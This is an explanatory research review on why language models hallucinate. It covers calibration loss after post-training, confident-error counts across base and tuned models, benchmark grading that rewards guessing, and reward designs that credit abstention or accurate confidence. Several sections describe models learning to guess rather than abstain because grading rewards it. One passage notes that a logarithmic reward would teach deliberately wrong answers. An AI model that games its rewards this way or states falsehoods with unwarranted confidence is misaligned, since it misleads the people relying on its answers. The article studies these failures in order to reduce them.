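At the largest size, SFT nearly doubled the share of true answers, but almost all of the gain came from answers that were true but uninformative. This model seems to have learned caution from its demonstrators more than a habit of making things up. Reinforcement learning then replaced most of the uninformative answers with informative true ones. The models' ranking also depends on the prompt. When the researchers instructed the models to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, the largest SFT model gave true answers 85.2% of the time, compared with 61.0% for InstructGPT.

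TruthfulQA's questions are about popular myths, which appear often in web text, so it is a poor test of how a model handles rare facts. But the results show that SFT on human-written answers doesn't necessarily make a model say more false things.

### GPT-4's calibration plots

The best-known evidence on confidence comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI took questions from the multiple-choice exam MMLU and compared the probability GPT-4 gave each option with how often that option was right. For the base model, the two matched almost perfectly, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007. After reinforcement learning, the ECE rose to 0.074.

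Post-training hardly changed GPT-4's accuracy. On the multiple-choice sections of a range of academic and professional exams, the base model averaged 73.7% and the model trained with reinforcement learning averaged 74.0%. Although confidence was measured on a different test, MMLU, the two results together suggest that post-training changed GPT-4's confidence much more than its error rate.

The example of Edda Morrow shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model gives her three possible birthdays probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that these are accurate over many such people. Post-training then raises the first to 0.96 and lowers the others to 0.02 each, without teaching the model anything about botanists. If the model always gives the most likely date, it is still right 50% of the time, but its errors now have a confidence of 0.96 instead of 0.5. If errors count as confident at 0.95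 or above, confident errors go from none to half of all answers.

Kalai and colleagues reprint GPT-4's two plots to support their premise that base models are well calibrated. The plots measure confidence in a choice among four lettered answers, but the proof requires generative calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) comes closer to ordinary use by letting models answer freely and grouping the answers by meaning. Base models were well calibrated over these groups, even at a billion parameters or fewer.

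The same paper compares three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and the SFT model were better calibrated than the third, which had also been through direct preference optimization (DPO) and was significantly miscalibrated. The proposed explanation is that pretraining and SFT use a "proper" loss, which a model minimizes by matching the true probabilities, and DPO doesn't. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also found that DPO gave the worst calibration of the four methods compared.

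### Ten to 35 times as many confident errors

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, counted confident errors by putting 22,267 questions to five open base models and to the post-trained version of each. About 12,500 of the questions came from PopQA, which covers Wikidata facts about famous and obscure subjects, and the rest came from TriviaQA.

A wrong answer counted as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. Because this is an average per token, longer answers can meet the threshold with a lower total probability. A one-token answer needs a probability of 0.95, a three-token answer needs 0.95³, or about 0.86, and a 40-token answer needs about 0.13.

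The last column of this table combines the paper's separate accuracy figures for PopQA and TriviaQA, weighted by the number of questions:

| Model | Confident errors, base → tuned | Accuracy in the main results | Accuracy in the breakdown by dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 1,366 | 52.3% → 41.6% | 35.8% → 47.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 1,768 | 45.9% → 37.9% | 41.2% → 51.4% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 → 596 | 55.3% → 45.6% | 39.3% → 51.3% |
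| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 → 560 | 57.7% → 47.6% | – |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 → 2,061 | 51.0% → 43.4% | 47.1% → 56.9% |

Confident errors rose by a factor of 10 to 35 after post-training. Two annotators examined 500 of them and judged 493 to be false, such as the claim that Ian Fleming wrote *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold*. Confident correct answers also became more common, but by a smaller factor. In the main results, 96–97% of the base models' answers above the threshold were correct, compared with 74–90% of the tuned models' answers. The threshold is therefore a good way to decide which of the base models' answers to trust, but a poor one for most of the tuned models.

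Even so, only 5–16% of the tuned models' wrong answers were confident by this definition. The rest fell below the threshold.

### Do total errors rise?

The two accuracy columns contradict each other. In the main results, every base model beats its tuned version by 8 to 11 points, but in the breakdown by dataset, every tuned version beats its base model by 10 to 12 points. For Qwen3-8B, the main results imply that total errors rose from 12,036 to 13,761, while the breakdown implies that they fell from 13,079 to 10,814. Huang and colleagues don't explain the difference, so we can't tell from their paper whether post-training creates errors overall.

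The paper's counts of confident errors also vary between tables, with 38, 23 or 63 for the LLaMA-3.1-8B base model. But every version of the comparison between base models and their official tuned releases shows at least a tenfold rise in confident errors, so that finding looks much more reliable than anything the paper implies about accuracy.

A cleaner study found that instruction-tuned models were more accurate on MMLU than their base versions, but also considerably more overconfident. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using the same prompt for both members of each pair. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points, from about 0.06 to 0.19.

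A multiple-choice exam with four options doesn't test how well a model recalls a name or a date, and it doesn't let the model abstain. The evidence on free-form answers is mixed. OpenAI reports that post-training improved GPT-4's results on measures of factuality, while Lin and colleagues observed that standard post-training often leads models to state more false facts.

Total error rates also can't show which errors are new. A tuned model might forget some facts, as in the SFT experiments, while learning to recall others, and its accuracy would reflect only the net change. To separate these effects, researchers would have to track the model's answer to each question through training and check whether each confident error replaced a correct answer, a hesitant wrong answer or an abstention.

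Huang and colleagues measured where the first token of the right answer ranked when a model made a confident error, which gives a hint about what the models had stored. On PopQA, the median rank was 42nd for Mistral-7B and 16th for Qwen3-8B, and on TriviaQA it was 6th and 5th. On PopQA's obscure subjects, the right answer usually ranked far from the top, which fits a gap in the model's knowledge better than a near miss. But these ranks don't establish where the answer ranked before post-training.

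### Which stage raises confidence

Tülu 3 is a series of models built on LLaMA-3.1-8B, and its developers have released a version from each stage of training. Huang and colleagues put all 22,267 questions to each version:

| Stage | Confident errors | Confident right answers, as a share of all questions | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 6.5% | 4% |
| After SFT | 258 | 13.3% | 8% |
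| After DPO | 621 | 21.3% | 12% |
| After reinforcement learning | 852 | 24.6% | 13% |

SFT added 195 of the 789 extra confident errors, DPO added 363 and reinforcement learning added 231, so three-quarters of the rise came after SFT. But SFT had the largest proportional effect, multiplying confident errors by about four, compared with 2.4 for DPO and 1.4 for reinforcement learning. The increase during SFT gives some support to the behavior-cloning claim, but the claim doesn't cover DPO or reinforcement learning, which don't train the model to copy a demonstrator's answers.

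The model's choice of first token also narrowed at every stage. Its entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability, fell from 3.63 to 1.94, roughly equivalent to going from an even choice among 38 tokens to one among seven.

The developers changed both the data and the training method at each stage, so the sequence can't say which of them mattered. A more controlled experiment kept both fixed and varied only the amount of DPO. For a single pair of answers, the DPO loss is

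$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma(\beta\Delta),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\beta$ is a constant and $\Delta$ measures how far training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The loss keeps falling as $\Delta$ grows, however large $\Delta$ already is. Nothing in the formula tells the model to stop at a level of confidence that its knowledge supports.

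Huang and colleagues started with a tuned version of Mistral-7B that made 1,615 confident errors. One epoch of DPO on 3,000 pairs of answers raised this only slightly, to 1,630. After eight epochs it had reached 2,409, and accuracy had dropped from 47.6% to 43.8%. When they capped $\beta\Delta$, with a lower cap for questions on which the original model was uncertain, the model made 1,559 confident errors after eight epochs and accuracy stayed at 47.6%.

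This is good evidence that preference optimization can cause confident errors, since the two runs differed only in the cap. It is weaker evidence about how much an ordinary amount of DPO contributes, because one epoch had so small an effect. The starting model had also already been post-trained, which may have caused much of the possible increase before either run began.

### Does the calibration premise survive?

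Kalai and colleagues' lower bound constrains a finished model only if $\delta$ is still small after post-training.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested a related ability. They asked models to produce answers in stated proportions, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%, and repeated each request 200 times. They measured the gap between the target proportions $p$ and the observed proportions $q$ by total variation distance,

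$$\mathrm{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|,$$

which is 0 for a perfect match. GPT-4o answered A every time, for a distance of 0.3. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of its replies.

OLMo 2, another model with public versions from each stage, had an average distance of 0.236 as a base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. SFT accounts for about 40% of the total increase. When Jang and colleagues scaled the change that SFT had made to OLMo 2's parameters, the distance was 0.317 with the full change and 0.410 with 125% of it. More pretraining did not increase the distance in Qwen2.5-Coder, which was pretrained on trillions of extra tokens and scored 0.168, slightly better than the ordinary Qwen2.5 base model at 0.203. The instruction-tuned version scored 0.540.

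The targets in these tests were proportions stated in a prompt, not the model's training distribution, so the results don't measure $\delta$. The base models weren't good samplers either, and all three that Jang and colleagues compared with their tuned versions failed on both of the more complicated five-way targets. Still, a model that gives nearly the same answer every time is unlikely to reproduce the variety of its pretraining text, so $\delta$ probably doesn't stay small.

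Losing calibration reduces errors only if probability moves toward true answers or abstentions. In these experiments, it moved toward the answer that was already most likely, or at least toward a single answer. Knowledge of the distribution also seems to remain. When Jang and colleagues asked models to describe the target proportions instead of producing a sample, the average distance fell from 0.52 to 0.03.

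### Prompts, answer length and decoding

Tuned models normally receive questions in a chat format, with markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Huang and colleagues removed this formatting from three tuned models:

| Model | Confident errors: base | Tuned, with chat format | Tuned, without chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
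| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

The paper concludes that changes to the parameters account for most of the increase, but its numbers don't really support this. Removing the chat format eliminated 49% of the increase for Mistral, 85% for LLaMA and 66% for Qwen. The remaining rise was still at least fourfold over the base models, so training clearly had an effect, but the format made the larger difference for two of the three models.

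The test wasn't quite fair. The base models' prompt included two sample questions with answers and an instruction to give only the name, whereas the tuned models' plain prompt contained just the question. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues kept the prompt the same and found that formatting had a much smaller effect. Adding the chat format raised the ECE by 2.7 points, on top of the 13.1 points from tuning. Formatting may matter less when the only possible answers are four letters.

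The researchers also found that a tuned model rated the same answer as more likely to be right when it appeared in the model's own turn than when it appeared in the user's. The difference averaged 16 to 27 points, depending on how they asked for the rating. So part of the overconfidence that users see comes from the answer being in the model's turn.

Answer length can change which model appears to make more confident errors. In a second sequence of models, built on Mistral-7B, Huang and colleagues counted 186 confident errors for the base model, 13 after SFT and 655 after DPO. But the SFT model answered in sentences of about 10 to 12 tokens, compared with three for the base model. Words like "the" and "official" have plausible alternatives, so they lower the average token probability even when the model gives the name a high probability. With the threshold at 0.80, the SFT model made more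 confident errors than the base model (1,473 compared with 1,341). The Tülu 3 models all gave answers of about three tokens, which makes comparisons within that sequence more trustworthy.

Huang and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next token. Chat products often add some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.7, Mistral repeated its confident errors 68% of the time and Qwen3-8B 72%. At 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, the rates fell to 44% and 50%. Most of the other replies were also wrong, since the right answer came up at most about 12% of the time.

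Higher confidence can also make a model more accurate under sampling, but not under greedy decoding. In the example of Morrow's birthday, when both models sample from their own probabilities, the base model is right 38% of the time and the more confident model 49%. With greedy decoding, both are right 50% of the time. A developer who compared them by sampling would conclude that post-training had reduced errors, though it had added no knowledge.

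### Larger models

Most of these comparisons use small models, because outsiders can run them only where a developer has released the base model. The damage to calibration may shrink with size. In all three families that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, tuning hurt the larger model less:

| Family | Rise in ECE, smaller model | Rise in ECE, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) | 0.05 | 0.02 |
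| Qwen3 (4 and 30 billion) | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Gemma 3 (4 and 27 billion) | 0.32 | 0.12 |

*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found a similar difference between two generations of OpenAI models on questions from the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4 was right on 93% of the answers to which it gave an average probability of 0.96, while GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of its answers at a similar probability.

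In Huang and colleagues' main results, the tuned Qwen3-14B made confident errors more often than the smaller tuned Qwen3-8B. But the step from 8 to 14 billion parameters is small, and both models answered from memory rather than choosing from a list. The factor of 10 to 35 therefore applies to small open models answering short factual questions, and it may not carry over to the much larger models most people use.

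## Training rewards that favor guessing

A third explanation of hallucination is that developers score answers in a way that favors guessing. If "I don't know" scores no better than a wrong answer, guessing can't lower a model's score. In the Tülu 3 models, three-quarters of the rise in confident errors came after SFT, when training no longer involved copying a demonstrator's answers.

Kalai and colleagues use this argument, which complements their proof about pretraining, to explain why hallucination persists after post-training. Base models already guess, and the usual scoring does little to discourage this during later training.

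### Abstention under right-or-wrong grading

Kalai and colleagues call a grader binary if it scores every response 0 or 1 and every abstention 0. For a model taking the test, they treat this rule as known and the answer key as uncertain, with a probability for each possible key. They prove that abstaining is never the best response, whatever those probabilities are.

The proof is short. Every possible key gives a 1 to at least one response $r$ that isn't an abstention, so

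$$\sum_{r}\Pr[r \text{ is right}] \ge 1,$$

where the sum runs over all responses except abstentions. There are finitely many of these, so at least one must have a probability above zero. That probability is its expected score, while an abstention's expected score is exactly zero.

On a test of 3,650 birthdays as obscure as Edda Morrow's, a model that guessed at random would get about 10 right and 3,640 wrong. If the test gave points for correct answers and no penalty for wrong ones, that model would still outscore one that answered "I don't know" every time.

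The result identifies the best strategy but doesn't show that any model has learned it. A model would learn it only if developers used such scores as training rewards or to choose between versions of the model. In their blog post, Kalai and colleagues accept that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten benchmarks used in popular leaderboards to see how common binary grading is. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including tests of graduate-level science, competition mathematics and software repair. The exception was WildBench, which uses a language model to grade replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a made-up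 answer. Language model graders also sometimes mark wrong answers as right, which further rewards guessing.

Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and some of them hardly test factual recall. SWE-bench runs tests on a software patch, and IFEval checks whether a model followed instructions such as avoiding commas. A habit of guessing learned on such tasks might carry over to questions about birthdays, but a survey of grading rules can't establish that. The survey does show that the best-known benchmarks gave developers little reason to teach models to abstain. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found a similar gap in the reports that accompanied nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none reported calibration.

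### Confidence targets

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks deduct points for wrong answers and state the deduction in the question. The instructions would set a confidence target $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

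which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$.

For a target of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper gives 2, but under its own formula a penalty of 2 corresponds to a target of two-thirds.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so the model should give it. At 70%, the average is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should abstain. In the example of Morrow's three possible birthdays, the best guess has a 50% chance of being right and would lose a point on average.

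Some exams already deduct marks for errors, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want test instructions to state how confident a model should be before answering, because a single model can then perform best at every threshold by answering only when its confidence is high enough. Without a stated threshold, developers have to choose between a model that guesses more and one that abstains more. Kalai and colleagues also want to change the main benchmarks rather than add more hallucination tests, because they expect developers to neglect those in favor of accuracy scores.

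Instructions alone won't help an overconfident model. If post-training has raised its probability for "9 October" to 0.96 when the real chance is 0.5, the model will answer even when told to do so only above 0.75 confidence, and it will lose a point on average. Using the same scoring rule as a training reward could correct this, because the reward depends on whether the answer is right, not on the model's confidence.

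### Reinforcement learning with three outcomes

John Schulman and Yoav Goldberg both saw reinforcement learning as a way to teach models when to abstain. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, so a model that keeps getting one kind of question wrong receives lower rewards on those questions without anyone having to list the gaps in its knowledge. But this works only if abstaining earns a higher reward than answering wrongly.

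In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this condition directly. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, both already instruction-tuned, on questions from the CRAG benchmark. One version of the reward gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention. The other was the same except that an abstention scored 0.

The training algorithm draws a group of responses to each question and raises the probability of those that score above the group average. With the three-valued reward, an abstention scores above average exactly when the group contains more wrong answers than right ones. With the two-valued reward, an abstention never scores above average, and training makes abstention less likely whenever the group contains a right answer.

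If every response in the group is wrong or an abstention, the binary reward gives them all the same score, and the model learns nothing from comparing them. This would usually happen when the model is asked for a birthday it can only guess. So the pressure to guess probably comes from questions where guesses sometimes succeed, then spreads to questions where they almost never do.

The table shows the results for Llama, averaged over CRAG and three other sets of questions, when the model had to answer from memory. The abstention rates are what remains after right and wrong answers:

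| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| SFT on right answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| SFT with "I don't know" for unknown answers | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, two-valued reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, three-valued reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The last two rows come from the same model, data and algorithm. Changing the score for an abstention from −1 to 0 removed about two-thirds of the errors and lowered accuracy by 5.7 points. Qwen's accuracy fell more, from 28.6% to 18.6%, while its errors fell from 70.6% to 12.9%.

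The SFT model with "I don't know" targets abstained almost as often as the best model but was poor at selecting which questions to answer. When it answered, it was right 37% of the time, about the same as the released model (38%). The model trained with the three-valued reward was right 60% of the time. On school mathematics problems, the SFT model abstained 91.3% of the time, while the model trained with the three-valued reward abstained only 2.7% of the time and its accuracy rose slightly, from 83.0% to 84.6%.

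This fits Schulman's view that SFT can show a model how to express doubt but not when to express it. SFT did teach selective abstention in the TriviaQA experiment, though, so this isn't a general rule. Even in this study, the corresponding Qwen model was right on 46% of the questions it answered, up from 27% before training.

Ordinary SFT produced the most errors in the table, and the model stopped abstaining entirely. The behavior-cloning account predicts both results, but the model's accuracy on the mathematics problems also fell from 83.0% to 16.3%, perhaps because it had learned to give short answers without working them out.

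### Changing the price of abstention

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. If right answers earn +1 and wrong ones −1, an answer with a probability $p$ of being right earns $2p-1$ on average. It beats an abstention that earns $a$ when

$$p > \frac{1+a}{2}.$$

The reward therefore sets a confidence target, even though the model never sees one. This table gives the results for Llama on CRAG when the researchers supplied retrieved documents with each question:

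| Reward for abstaining | Implied confidence target | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Errors fall and abstentions rise at each step, as the formula predicts. Even a penalty for abstaining reduced errors by about a third, as long as it was smaller than the penalty for a wrong answer. Wei and colleagues prefer a reward of 0 because it gives the highest "truthfulness" score, defined as right answers minus wrong ones. But that score is the same as the reward they used in training, so it can't show that 0 is right for every use. A doctor, for example, might prefer the last row because it has the fewest errors.

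They also tried giving abstentions +1 on questions that the model had failed in all 256 attempts before training. This didn't help the three-valued version, whose average error rate was 18.9% with the extra reward and 18.8% without it. They attribute this to the list of unknown questions staying fixed while the model changed. Identifying those questions in advance brought no benefit, which supports the case for reinforcement learning.

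These experiments suggest that the reward matters more as a remedy for hallucination than as a cause. Before this training, Llama gave wrong answers to 53.1% of the questions when answering from memory. The two-valued reward raised that rate by 10 percentage points, while the three-valued reward lowered it by 33. With documents supplied, the two-valued reward even reduced errors on CRAG, from 43.5% to 39.5%, because the model got better at finding the answer. However, the released Llama had already been through post-training, so its original 53.1% error rate can't all be attributed to pretraining.

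### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model could also keep answering and say how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to write a confidence $q$ after each answer, with the reward

$$R = c - (q-c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts. For an answer with a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward simplifies to

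$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The model's average reward is highest when it sets $q$ equal to $p$. That reward is $p^2$, which increases with $p$, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. For Morrow, "9 October" earns an average of 0.25 with a stated confidence of 50% and 0 with a stated confidence of 100%.

Some penalties for inaccurate confidence don't work. Using the logarithmic score, for example, would teach the model to give deliberately wrong answers to hard questions. An answer with a 20% chance of being right earns about −0.30 on average even if the model states 20% confidence, while an answer that is certain to be wrong earns 0 if the model states zero confidence.

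Damani and colleagues started from the base model Qwen2.5-7B and trained it on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They compared their reward with an ordinary one that counts only right answers, using the expected calibration error (ECE) of the stated confidence:

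| | Accuracy, training task | ECE, training task | Accuracy, six other datasets | ECE, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new reward greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. The evidence that ordinary rewards damage calibration is weaker. The ordinary reward reduced calibration error on the training task and increased it by only 0.06 on the other datasets. The model also had no practice at stating its confidence, because training with the ordinary reward never required it.

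The stated confidence was still an imperfect guide on unfamiliar tasks. Given one right and one wrong answer from the other datasets, the model trained with the new reward rated the right one higher about 68% of the time, while the ordinary model did so 50% of the time, no better than chance.

This reward doesn't teach a model to abstain. Since $p^2$ is never negative, a model that has no idea when Ruth Calloway was born does best by giving a date and stating a confidence of about 0.3%. A reader who sees that figure won't be misled, but a test that counts all wrong answers would still record an error. The method therefore reduces confident falsehoods much more than errors overall.

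### Error and abstention in current models

In OpenAI's 2025 comparison of two models on SimpleQA, the ranking depends on the penalty for wrong answers. On accuracy alone, the older o4-mini beats gpt-5-thinking-mini by two points. With a penalty of 1 point per error, o4-mini scores −51 and the newer model −4, because o4-mini gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. The newer model scores higher at any confidence target above about 4%.

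AA-Omniscience, the test of hard factual questions described earlier, ranks models by an index that deducts one point for each error, which is equivalent to a confidence target of 0.5. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported in November that the best models scored only slightly above 0, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. By late 2026 the top score was 54, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), although this version dropped questions that had become too easy.

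Gemini 4 Carbon had that top score. Its score and 11% hallucination rate imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, and abstained or was partly right on the rest. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right and scored 46, so it must have got 22% wrong. Fable is better if the penalty for errors is small, but Carbon is better for confidence targets above about 35%. Gemini 4 Argon gave wrong answers to only 4% of the questions it didn't get fully right, so it got at most 4% of all the questions wrong.

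Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. Whatever Sol's accuracy was, wrong answers therefore fell by at least 45% as a share of all questions. Sol was newer than gpt-5-thinking-mini but almost never abstained when it couldn't answer correctly, so OpenAI's progress on abstention between 2025 and 2026 was not steady.

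These gains suggest that Kalai and colleagues were too pessimistic about benchmarks. They expected separate tests of hallucination to have little effect, yet the leading models improved enormously in a year on one such test, AA-Omniscience. The scores can't show whether the test encouraged that improvement. Other benchmarks have also begun to penalize invented facts. In a test of legal work that Artificial Analysis runs with the company Harvey, an otherwise perfect document gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, so leaving out a doubtful claim can be safer than including it.

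The differences between models also limit what pretraining can explain. Carbon failed to get about 41% of the questions fully right, but it gave wrong answers to only about 5%. Gaps in knowledge or recall explain why a model can't answer, but not why it gives a false answer instead of abstaining. The pretraining proof allows for this because it constrains only calibrated models. But pretraining alone can't determine a finished model's error rate if models with similar accuracy differ so much in how often they give wrong answers.

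Comparisons between products can't show that rewards caused the difference, because the models also differ in pretraining, SFT data and size. *TruthRL* provides better evidence because it changed only the reward. Reasoning before answering may also reduce guessing. OpenAI found that its o1 models, which reason at length, left more SimpleQA questions unanswered than its GPT-4o models, and suggested that reasoning helps a model recognize what it doesn't know. But reasoning can't be enough by itself, because o4-mini also reasons before answering and almost never abstained.
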